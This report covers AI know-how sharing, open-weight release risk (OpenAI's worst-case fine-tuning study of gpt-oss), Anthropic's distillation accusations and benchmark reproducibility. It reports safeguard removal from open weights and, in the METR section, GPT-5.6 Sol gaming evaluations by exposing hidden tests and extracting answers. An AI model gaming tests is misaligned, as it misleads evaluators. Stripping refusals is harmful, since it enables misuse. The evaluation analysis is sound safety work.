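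DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a short software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model, provided they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek also explicitly permits users to train other models on R1's answers. Meta's licence for its Llama models is more restrictive. It forbids a list of uses and requires users to credit Llama. A company whose services had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for separate permission. Both licences cover some of DeepSeek's smaller models, because DeepSeek made them by further training Llama. Neither licence obliges the developer to give someone rebuilding the model training data, a recipe or help.

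### What Microsoft learned from OpenAI

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that his company had received OpenAI's "know-how" as well as a licence, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), a local news site that covered the trial. Microsoft had also obtained the right to place 20 full-time employees at OpenAI, and in future it may place one for every ten people OpenAI employs. It is unclear how this fits with the winding down of research transfers.

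Such a right resembles technical assistance. Employees who sit with the developers can watch them decide which experiment to stop, and can ask them why. Charnock and colleagues want to embed evaluators for a similar reason. However, an evaluator uses the answers to judge the developer's claims, and confidentiality terms usually prevent any other use.

Nadella testified that he wanted Microsoft to keep building its own knowledge because it was outsourcing much of its core development and becoming heavily dependent on OpenAI, according to GeekWire, a technology news site. In a 2022 internal email, he had worried that Microsoft would become the new IBM and OpenAI the new Microsoft. IBM had chosen Microsoft's software for its personal computers in the 1980s, and Microsoft went on to dominate the industry.

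Semafor reported in June 2024 that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, had been examining the secret algorithms behind models such as GPT-4. Some of Microsoft's engineers already knew the algorithms well because they had helped to build the computers used for training. Microsoft's rights covered products that OpenAI had launched, but not experimental research.

That boundary seems to have caused trouble over o1. The Information's *Microsoft's AI Guru Wants Independence From OpenAI* reports that Suleyman asked OpenAI staff how o1 worked on a video call in autumn 2024. He was annoyed, according to the article, that OpenAI had not given Microsoft documentation on how it had trained the model to reason before answering. A few months later DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, published a working method for training such models, and Microsoft may have learned more about this from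 DeepSeek's paper than it had through its contract with OpenAI.

Windows Central's *Microsoft reportedly lacks the know-how to fully leverage OpenAI's tech* describes a different kind of failure. An unnamed person familiar with the partnership claimed that Microsoft held the rights but did not know how to use the technology, or even what to ask, and that OpenAI was tired of explaining it. The same person said OpenAI could share a new product as late as possible, so that Microsoft could announce it on time but would struggle to build the same thing. If both claims are true, Microsoft had two separate problems. OpenAI could fix the late delivery by sending the documents, but they would help less if Microsoft's staff did not know what to ask. Auditors may have the second problem too, since a right to interview engineers is of little use to someone who doesn't know what usually goes wrong in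 training.

Nadella had earlier made the opposite claim. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Nadella told a magazine that Microsoft had "all the IP rights and all the capability". According to The American Bazaar, he later said in court that he had wanted to reassure customers that they could count on Microsoft. During the same crisis, he offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees. The offer suggests he did not think the rights alone were enough, though he may mainly have wanted to keep the employees from joining a competitor.

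Microsoft's own models are not enough to establish whether the company lacked know-how. Mint's *Microsoft is on a new AI journey after reworked OpenAI deal* reports that Suleyman called the models it released in spring 2026 "mid-class" and blamed a shortage of computing power inside the company. Microsoft had spent $160 billion on capital investment in six quarters and still did not have enough computing power for both its customers and its researchers. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that, until October 2025, the contract had also forbidden Microsoft to pursue AGI and limited the size of the models it could train. Even a company with perfect know-how would have fallen behind under the same restrictions.

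The limit on model size may also have contributed to Microsoft's lack of know-how. Engineers learn to train very large models by training them, and Microsoft had agreed not to. It had also given OpenAI computing power that its own teams could have used for practice. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that it would take several years before Microsoft was fully on the path to developing frontier models. In June 2026, Microsoft presented MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that it said it had trained from scratch without drawing on OpenAI's models (Sweezy, 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*). It did this within eight months of the contract change, which suggests that its staff already knew a good deal but does not show whether they had learned it from OpenAI.

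### A laser and a vaccine

*The TEA Set*, a 1974 study by the British sociologist Harry Collins, examined the same question among physicists trying to copy a new laser. The TEA laser sends an electrical discharge through gas at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had one working in 1968 and made it public in 1970, and several British laboratories then tried to build their own. They had experienced physicists, published articles and, in some cases, detailed reports, but no laboratory Collins studied succeeded from written sources alone.

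Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with people who had built a working laser. Talking to someone who knew the literature but had never built one did not help. Contact with a successful builder did not guarantee success either, and the laboratories that succeeded usually needed repeated visits or telephone calls over a long period.

One reason was the length of the wires. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how far apart they are. In this laser, the wires between the capacitor, which stores the charge, and the electrodes had to be short, so a builder could follow the diagram correctly and still have a laser that did not work. Some physicists with working lasers hadn't realised that the length mattered. This kind of knowledge is called tacit. People use it without having put it into words, and may be unable to when asked.

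In later work, Collins described how Western laboratories took about 20 years to match Russian measurements of how well sapphire crystals keep vibrating, a property of interest to designers of gravitational-wave detectors. A group in Glasgow succeeded only after working with visitors from Moscow. The delay came partly from missing skill and partly from doubt about whether the Russian figures were right.

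A South African company, Afrigen, did better without the original developer's help. In 2021, the World Health Organization chose Afrigen to lead a project to teach producers in poorer countries to make mRNA vaccines, and Afrigen decided to copy Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. Moderna had promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, which worked much like a free patent licence. But it declined to share its manufacturing process or send staff to help.

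Afrigen still had much to work with. Researchers at Stanford University had published the vaccine's genetic sequence, which they read from leftover drops in used vials. The patents and scientific literature described much of the chemistry, and scientists at the University of the Witwatersrand and elsewhere had experience with mRNA. By February 2022, less than eight months after the WHO announced the project, Afrigen had made small laboratory batches.

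It still had to produce larger quantities with consistent quality, test them in people and satisfy regulators before it had a vaccine for patients. WHO officials thought Moderna's help could shorten the path to an approved product by a year or more. Similarly, a team rebuilding an AI model may reach the original's score on one mathematics test long before it has a service that is reliable and safe for millions of people.

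The two cases differ mainly in how much relevant skill the copiers already had. Making mRNA was a fairly standard procedure by 2021, but hardly anyone in Britain had built a TEA laser in 1970. Whether written instructions are complete therefore depends on what the reader already knows how to do. A paper that is sufficient for ByteDance may be useless to a company that has never trained a language model.

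### Buying a licence and hiring the people

AI companies often obtain know-how by hiring. Someone who changes jobs is allowed to use her general skills but not her former employer's secrets, and it can be hard to tell the two apart. If the new employer also buys a licence from the former one, it needs to worry less about the distinction.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection, including Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder, and Karén Simonyan, the chief scientist, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. The deal reportedly cost about $650 million. Inflection said its best model was slightly weaker than GPT-4, which Microsoft could already use, so the technology was probably not the main attraction. Britain's competition authority decided that the arrangement counted as a merger even though Microsoft had not bought the company, partly because the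 team had brought its know-how to Microsoft. It then cleared the deal. Simonyan later became chief scientist of the Microsoft team meant to build frontier models.

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, made a similar agreement in December 2025 with Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running finished models. Groq announced that it had granted Nvidia a non-exclusive licence to its technology, and that its founder Jonathan Ross, its president and other employees would join Nvidia to help develop the licensed technology. CNBC reported a price of about $20 billion. Groq can keep using its own designs because the licence is non-exclusive, but without some of the people who understood them best.

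These deals show that large companies consider the combination valuable, but they are weaker evidence about know-how than the prices suggest, because a buyer may also want to keep talented people away from competitors or avoid the delay and scrutiny of an ordinary takeover. Hiring also gets a company only what the new staff know, so Microsoft could not learn from the Inflection team how OpenAI had trained o1.

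### Is AI know-how mostly code?

There is a good case that tacit knowledge matters less for AI than for lasers. Somebody has to build a laser from its circuit diagram, and may not be told about details such as wire length. Running a training program produces the model, and a copy of the program contains every instruction the original team gave its computers, including those the team never thought to mention.

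The R1 experience partly supports this. The ByteDance team would have found the missing settings in DeepSeek's training code if DeepSeek had published it, so on this view the apparent gap in know-how was a gap in the published code.

People who train large models reply that the code does not explain the decisions behind it. Someone had to choose the data, judge whether a result from a small experiment would hold for a large model, and work out why a run had failed. When training suddenly gets worse, the cause may be a bad batch of text, a faulty chip or a learning rate that is too high, and all three can look alike on a graph. Olmo 3's code records the data mixture Ai2 chose, but a reader would have to consult Ai2's other documents or its staff to learn why Ai2 rejected the alternatives.

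Engineers also have to deal with frequent interruptions when they train models on large clusters. Meta trained a language model called OPT-175B on 992 chips and published the team's logbook in 2022. Over about two months, hardware failures forced the engineers to restart training by hand at least 35 times. Two years later, Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 chips and counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or roughly one every three hours.

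But Meta reported that only three of the Llama 3 interruptions required significant manual work, and its software handled the rest. Meta's engineers had automated much of what they once did by hand, and another company could copy those programs if it had access to them. The logbook also recorded experience that normally stays with the staff. Know-how about AI therefore changes over time, as engineers convert it into code while larger models and new methods create problems that nobody has automated yet.

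A rebuilder needs more know-how the more her situation differs from the original developer's. With the same chips, data and code, she can largely follow the program. In practice she will have different chips, be unable to license some of the data, or want a model of another size. The original settings may then fail, and she has to know why the developer chose them. Microsoft would be in this position if it tried to build a successor to one of OpenAI's models from the methods it received. To keep selling the current model, it needs only the weights, the software that runs them and a licence.

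## The gpt-oss release and the copying of Claude: what sharing puts at risk

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two smaller models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but kept the training data to itself. This let anyone run the two models on their own computers, a right Microsoft had negotiated for OpenAI's models. Six months later, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying abilities from Claude, whose weights it has not published, by sending it millions of requests. OpenAI could study the danger before it released the weights, while Anthropic found out what buyers could do with Claude's answers after it had sold access to them.

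### Why nobody can recall released weights

Training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The trained model is about 65 gigabytes, so it fits on a memory stick, and it runs on a single high-end chip. Anyone who downloads it can copy it, pass it on and use it offline, and OpenAI could not delete those copies even if it took down its own.

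A company that keeps its model behind an interface can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. A developer permanently loses all these options when it releases the weights, as *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights also controls its safeguards. They can leave out the filters that block dangerous questions. They can also change the weights to remove refusals, which are learned behavior stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry. A developer can't easily forbid this while still allowing the harmless changes that make open weights attractive, such as adapting a model to a hospital's records. OpenAI made a version of gpt-oss without refusals, and it complied with nearly every harmful request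 while keeping its general abilities.

A developer can also try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from the pretraining text and roughly halved several biology datasets. The halving seems to have achieved little, since o4-mini, which was trained without it, did about as well as gpt-oss on biology tests once OpenAI had removed refusals from both models.

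### OpenAI's worst-case study

Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that a determined attacker will modify the model first. OpenAI therefore simulated such an attack before the release. It assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. It trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity, and published neither.

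OpenAI wanted to know whether these versions reached "High", the level at which its Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI compared the versions with its closed model o3, which it had already judged to be below High. OpenAI also wanted to know whether gpt-oss would be more dangerous than models that anyone could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528 (the May 2025 update of R1), Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

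| Test | Specially trained gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure practical knowledge in biology | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | Worse | Better |
| Long questions about biological threats | Worse | Level |
| Four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
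| Professional hacking challenges | 3 points worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on five simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

Much of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from better use of a web browser. Neither helped in cybersecurity, where the original model had not refused. It failed there for other reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss stayed below High and added only a little to the biological abilities of open models.

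The comparison with open models probably overstates gpt-oss's lead, because OpenAI did not give the other models the same special training. This supports OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little. The comparison with the High level, however, could understate what the model can do. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training sets were small and their tools simple, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. Because the weights stay available, attackers also have years to improve their methods. Most of the biology tests use harmless laboratory problems in place of dangerous ones.

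### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers received an early draft of the study, unpublished details of the training data, results from a trial on o4-mini, and an hour of questions and answers. METR (2025) reports that recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk and be feasible within 14 business days, and that it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

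The reviewers made 22 recommendations and labelled 12 of them urgent. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the urgent ones. It added training material on faulty lab procedures, updated a virology test, and reported models' refusals separately from their failures. It also built a new test from 52 procedures that experts had used in the lab and that nobody could find online. OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight.

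OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations. One was to rerun every test with software that samples several answers and picks the best, which OpenAI expected to make little difference. Another was to change how refusals were compared between open and closed models. The third, proposed by a reviewer, was to drop ProtocolQA, a test on published lab procedures, from the risk thresholds because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. METR notes that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. Without ProtocolQA, the case for rating o3 below High would have depended heavily on the newly built test, where o3 also fell short of the experts.

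METR had asked for the criteria themselves, the only one of its six urgent requests that it considered just partly met. The choice of criterion can change the result. On the test of obscure biological knowledge, every model beat the 63% scored by an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the 80% scored by the experts' most common answers taken together. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but did not say what they were, so METR could improve the experiment but could not check the conclusion OpenAI drew from it.

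### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI's comparison with other open models belongs to a general argument for releasing weights. Set out in full, it runs as follows.

1. Models with similar dangerous abilities are already open.
2. Nobody can withdraw those models.
3. People who want to do harm can use them about as easily as the new one.
4. The new release therefore gives such people little that they lack.
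5. Open weights have real benefits, so a developer may release the model if they outweigh the small added harm.

Few people dispute the benefits of open-weight models. AISI lists being able to use a model without sending data to a company, having a stable model that no provider can switch off, and doing safety research that needs the weights. In July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off an attack by OpenAI's agents.

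Whether similar models are already open can depend on the month of release. SecureBio found the specially trained gpt-oss generally more capable than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model it had for comparison. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still testing, and OpenAI judged that they had closed the gap. If OpenAI had released the same weights a few weeks earlier, the argument that similar models were already open would have been weaker. Later figures support OpenAI's judgment on general ability. Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, gives gpt-oss-120b 140.8 points, below DeepSeek R1-0528 at 142.2 and Qwen3 Thinking at 145.8, though the margins of error overlap.

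Two models with equal scores can still differ in how easy they are to use. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and needs a large server, while gpt-oss-120b fits on one chip. An attacker with little money might get more from the smaller model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only test scores, and that ease of running or retraining a model could also matter.

Even if every premise holds for each release, many small steps can add up. Suppose developers may release any model that scores at most *d* points above the best open one, which starts at *s*. After *n* releases, the best open model can score

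*s* + *n* × *d*

which has no upper limit. If a dangerous level lies 20 points away and each release may add 3, the seventh release crosses it, and none of the seven developers has broken the rule. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

An absolute limit would stop risk from climbing if every developer respected it. But once one developer crosses it, the next can say that the harm is already done, and may be right. The marginal-risk argument is therefore a reasonable way to estimate the effect of one release when the others are fixed, but it works badly as a rule for a whole industry, because each developer's decision changes the facts the next one relies on.

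### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models determines how much a release can add. Epoch AI and AISI estimate it by calculating how much earlier a closed model reached the best open model's score.

| Published | Measured by | Abilities | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
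| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for cyber abilities through most of 2025, so by its own tests the gap had narrowed. Epoch AI's October figure uses a different index, so it does not show that the gap widened again. AISI based its newer range on GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts the second result less because it rests on fewer tests.

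These figures support the marginal-risk argument for a developer whose model is as far behind as gpt-oss was, but weaken it for the leaders. If Anthropic or OpenAI published the weights of its best model, attackers would get its capabilities several months earlier than other open models would have provided them, and the people who repair software would have that much less time. AISI also warns that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that brought unusually large jumps in cyber ability in April 2026.

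Open models have since moved well beyond what OpenAI tested in 2025. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, though the simulation has no active defenders. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received them, for roughly $1,000 each.

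### The copying of Claude

Training a model on another model's answers, called distillation, doesn't require access to the other model's weights. Anthropic's post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) alleges that three companies distilled Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities sought, according to Anthropic |
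|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, steering away from politically sensitive topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Individual prompts looked harmless, but variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

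The three companies do not seem to have replied publicly. Outsiders cannot check the attribution because the post contains no logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and uses the case to argue for American export controls on chips. None of this makes Anthropic's claims false, but an independent investigator would want to see the account records.

Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method. It objects that the companies used false accounts and broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026), reporting the accusation, raised the question of where theft ends and standard practice begins. DeepSeek permits distillation of R1.

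The figures do not show how much any company gained. Hugging Face used 350,000 solutions from R1 for its small rebuilt model, more than twice the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would be ample by that measure. But an exchange may be one line or many pages, and Anthropic does not say how many were used to train a model.

### What answers can and cannot transfer

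In the simplest form of distillation, the student model reads the teacher's answer and training raises the probability that the student gives to each word in it. The quantity that training reduces, added up over all the words, is

loss = −log(probability the student gives to the teacher's word)

Suppose the teacher would continue a sentence with one of three words, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Someone with the weights can read all three probabilities at once, but a copier who sees only text gets one word per answer and needs many answers to learn the proportions. This helps to explain the millions of exchanges.

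The student can learn whatever the answers show, including how to break up a problem, lay out a program, and decide when to call a tool or check a result. It can also learn judgement. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. These explanations are useful training text, though they may differ from the reasoning that led to the answers.

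Abilities that a model never shows in its answers are harder to copy. Kimi K3 may be an example. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training it on answers from Claude Fable, whose filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks. In tests of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, the leading American models averaged 76.2% with their filters off, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3. The Decoder suggests that the filters had kept this ability out of the answers Moonshot could collect. The scores fit that explanation, but Moonshot may instead have trained less on cyberattacks, or not copied Fable at all.

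The teacher's answers also do not contain its architecture, training code or data, or its engineers' experience of keeping a large training run going. The student may be too small to learn everything it is shown, and it gets none of the teacher's external filters. It could learn to refuse from examples of refusals, but whoever is copying the model can leave those out, and Anthropic expects copied models to lack its safeguards.

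Measures against copying can make audits harder. Copiers exploited accounts for education and security research, so Anthropic has tightened its checks on them. Outside researchers depend on some of the same accounts. Anthropic is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. Copiers also want the model's reasoning text, which auditors need as part of grey-box access. A developer can give this text to an auditor under contract and withhold it from the public, but then everyone else has to rely on the auditor.

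### Theft of weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets everything a public release would have provided, without waiting months for open models to catch up. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff. It also defines five security levels. The lowest is meant to stop amateurs, the middle one to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees, and the highest to stop the most determined operations of the most capable states.

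RAND's scale is still in use, but companies now decide in their own policies which model needs which level. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommend RAND levels for models that reach particular dangerous abilities. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protection aimed mainly at attackers without a state's resources. One measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A file the size of gpt-oss-120b takes about an hour and a half to copy at 100 megabits a second, but six days at one megabit a second. The delay gives the company time to notice the copying. A frontier model's weights are probably much larger, so they would take longer to copy.

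### Which parts can do which harm

The marks in the table below are rough judgements of the risk if a developer gives a careless or dishonest outsider a complete copy of a part, or unrestricted access to staff. Supervised access would lower most of the marks. "Theft" means that sharing the part makes the weights easier to steal.

Personal data can leak from weights as well as from datasets and logs. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's GPT-2 to repeat names, telephone numbers and email addresses from its training text. A leak of personal data, such as someone's medical history, is harder to remedy than a leak of test questions, which a developer can replace if it can find experts to write new ones.

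| Part | Misuse | Theft | Faster rivals | Leaked personal data | Spoiled tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Weights | High | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Pretraining data | Medium | Low | High | High | Low |
| Post-training data and reward environments | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Training code and settings | Low | Low | High | Low | Low |
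| Serving software | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| System prompt and safety filters | High | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Harness and tests | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| Logs and incident records | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Internal documents | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Staff | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Answers through an interface | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Low |
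| Can the developer reverse the harm? | Not once weights are out; otherwise it can cut off access or change the filters | No | No, but the advantage fades | No | Yes, with new tests |

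## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: why a score cannot be checked without the test method

Companies that keep their weights private still publish test scores, and customers and rivals often have little else to judge the models by. In September 2026, OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, measured both scores, using a different harness for each.

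### Two ways to run one test

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games, and the score compares the number of moves the model needs with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

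| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning effort settings as well as different harnesses. At maximum effort, changing only the harness changes the score by 35.9 points. ARC Prize runs each setting once, so chance may explain some odd results, such as Astra scoring higher in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little.

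The harnesses differ in what the model retains between moves. OpenAI studied this problem in July with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plan behind those moves. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. If the model worked out on move 40 that a blue tile opens a door, it had to put that in its notes or work it out again on move 41.

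The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning, and it summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off the beginning. These two changes raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

The Standard figure is the right one for comparing models from different companies, because every model gets the same plain interface. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Provider Adapter figure is more useful to a customer who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's own memory features.

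One good reason to distrust elaborate harnesses is that engineers can build their own knowledge of a game into them. The Decoder describes a test where they had done this, in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on the familiar game with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This objection is weaker against the Provider Adapter, whose two features are not specific to the games. But the adapter is harder to audit because ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning it carries from one move to the next, so an outsider could reproduce the 99.9% score and still not know what the model had remembered.

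### How OpenAI and ARC Prize described the result

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. Its results table compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both run on the Standard harness. In a footnote, OpenAI disclosed that it had run Astra with its own harness and changed two settings, but not that the other two models had run without those changes.

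Journalists repeated the comparison. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says the site had printed 99.9% against 7.8% without a caveat. With the same harness for both scores, the comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large improvement. The lead over Opus 5 is less certain, because TNW also reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness Nvidia built.

ARC Prize published both figures and said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. For future models, it will report the scores from the two harnesses separately.

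Other numbers in OpenAI's announcement changed after publication. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies and found that five metrics had changed within about three hours. Astra's reported rate of hallucinations (false statements) on an internal OpenAI test changed from 4.2% to 2%, and TNW reports that it later went back to 4.2%. OpenAI told Fortune that it had fixed the numbers to reflect its best estimate of how the available models perform.

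The draft that journalists received before the launch gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%. That is its score at maximum effort, whereas the published table uses each model's best score at any effort, which probably explains why the published score is different. A reader who knew only the two percentages might have thought that the model had improved between the draft and the launch.

### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

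An evaluator can also get very different results from the same transcripts. In June 2026, METR estimated Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, its interim submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, Sol extracted source code that contained details of the expected answer.

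| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Anyone checking this conclusion would need those scores as well as METR's transcripts.

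OpenAI gave METR access through an interface to the final checkpoint of Sol, to a version without safeguards, and to the raw chain of thought. It also supplied a guide to setting up its Codex harness and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. The guide matters because an evaluator with unsuitable software can underestimate a model, as happened with Sol on the puzzle games. The chain of thought may show whether a model knew a shortcut was against the rules.

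In return, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, and that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public material. METR warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

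### The record that a re-run needs

Someone who wants to repeat a test needs the questions and a record with at least eight parts.

| Part of the record | What it should contain | Example of why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact checkpoint, its numerical precision and who hosts it | Sol in ordinary ChatGPT conversations differs slightly from Sol in OpenAI's interface for developers |
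| Harness | The code that connects the model to the test and manages its memory | At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% or 98.6% |
| Prompts | All instructions, including those that users don't see | On one programming test, OpenAI told Astra not to create excessive test files |
| Tools | Web search, running code and so on | With a code sandbox, Astra wrote its own maze solver for an ARC-AGI-3 game |
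| Budget | Reasoning effort, and limits on tokens, time and money | In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum |
| Number of attempts | Attempts per task, and how the tester combined them | Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a test of analysing software, in one attempt and 99.2% within four |
| Scoring rule | What counts as success, including after cheating | Sol's time horizon was about 11, 71 or over 270 hours |
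| Raw transcripts | The full output of every attempt | Others can look for cheating or apply another scoring rule without paying for a new run |

ARC Prize comes close to sharing its full test method. Its testing policy provides for open harness code, a configuration file for each model and replays of the games. The policy also limits each run to $10,000, yet every Astra run in the results table cost more than $17,000. ARC Prize may have had good reason to make an exception, but someone planning a re-run would want to know which limit applied.

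### How far chance can move a score

Suppose a model solves a proportion *p* of the *n* problems in a test. The standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves the score, is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test from Epoch AI, has 43 problems in its current version. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 43) ≈ 0.076, or 7.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that in each direction, so a score of 50% is compatible with a true ability from 35% to 65%. Halving the error would take four times as many problems.

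The formula treats the 43 problems as a random sample of all similar problems. Scores from re-runs on the same 43 problems will usually vary less, because a model solves some problems every time and never solves others. The error in a re-run reaches 7.6 points only if the model has a 50% chance of solving each problem.

This calculation requires the number of questions. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told reporters that Astra's system card did not give that number for the hallucination test. With 100 questions, a rate of 4.2% has a standard error of 2 points, so the drop to 2% could have been chance, but with 5,000 questions the standard error is 0.3 points and chance would not explain the drop.

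The FrontierMath scores in the same announcement raise a similar question, because OpenAI first credited Claude Fable 5.1 with 87.8%, then 78%, then 83%. A single attempt at 43 problems cannot produce 87.8%, since 37 correct answers make 86.0% and 38 make 88.4%. With 41 problems, 36, 32 and 34 correct answers would match the three scores in order. OpenAI may therefore have left out two problems, though it does not say so in its table.

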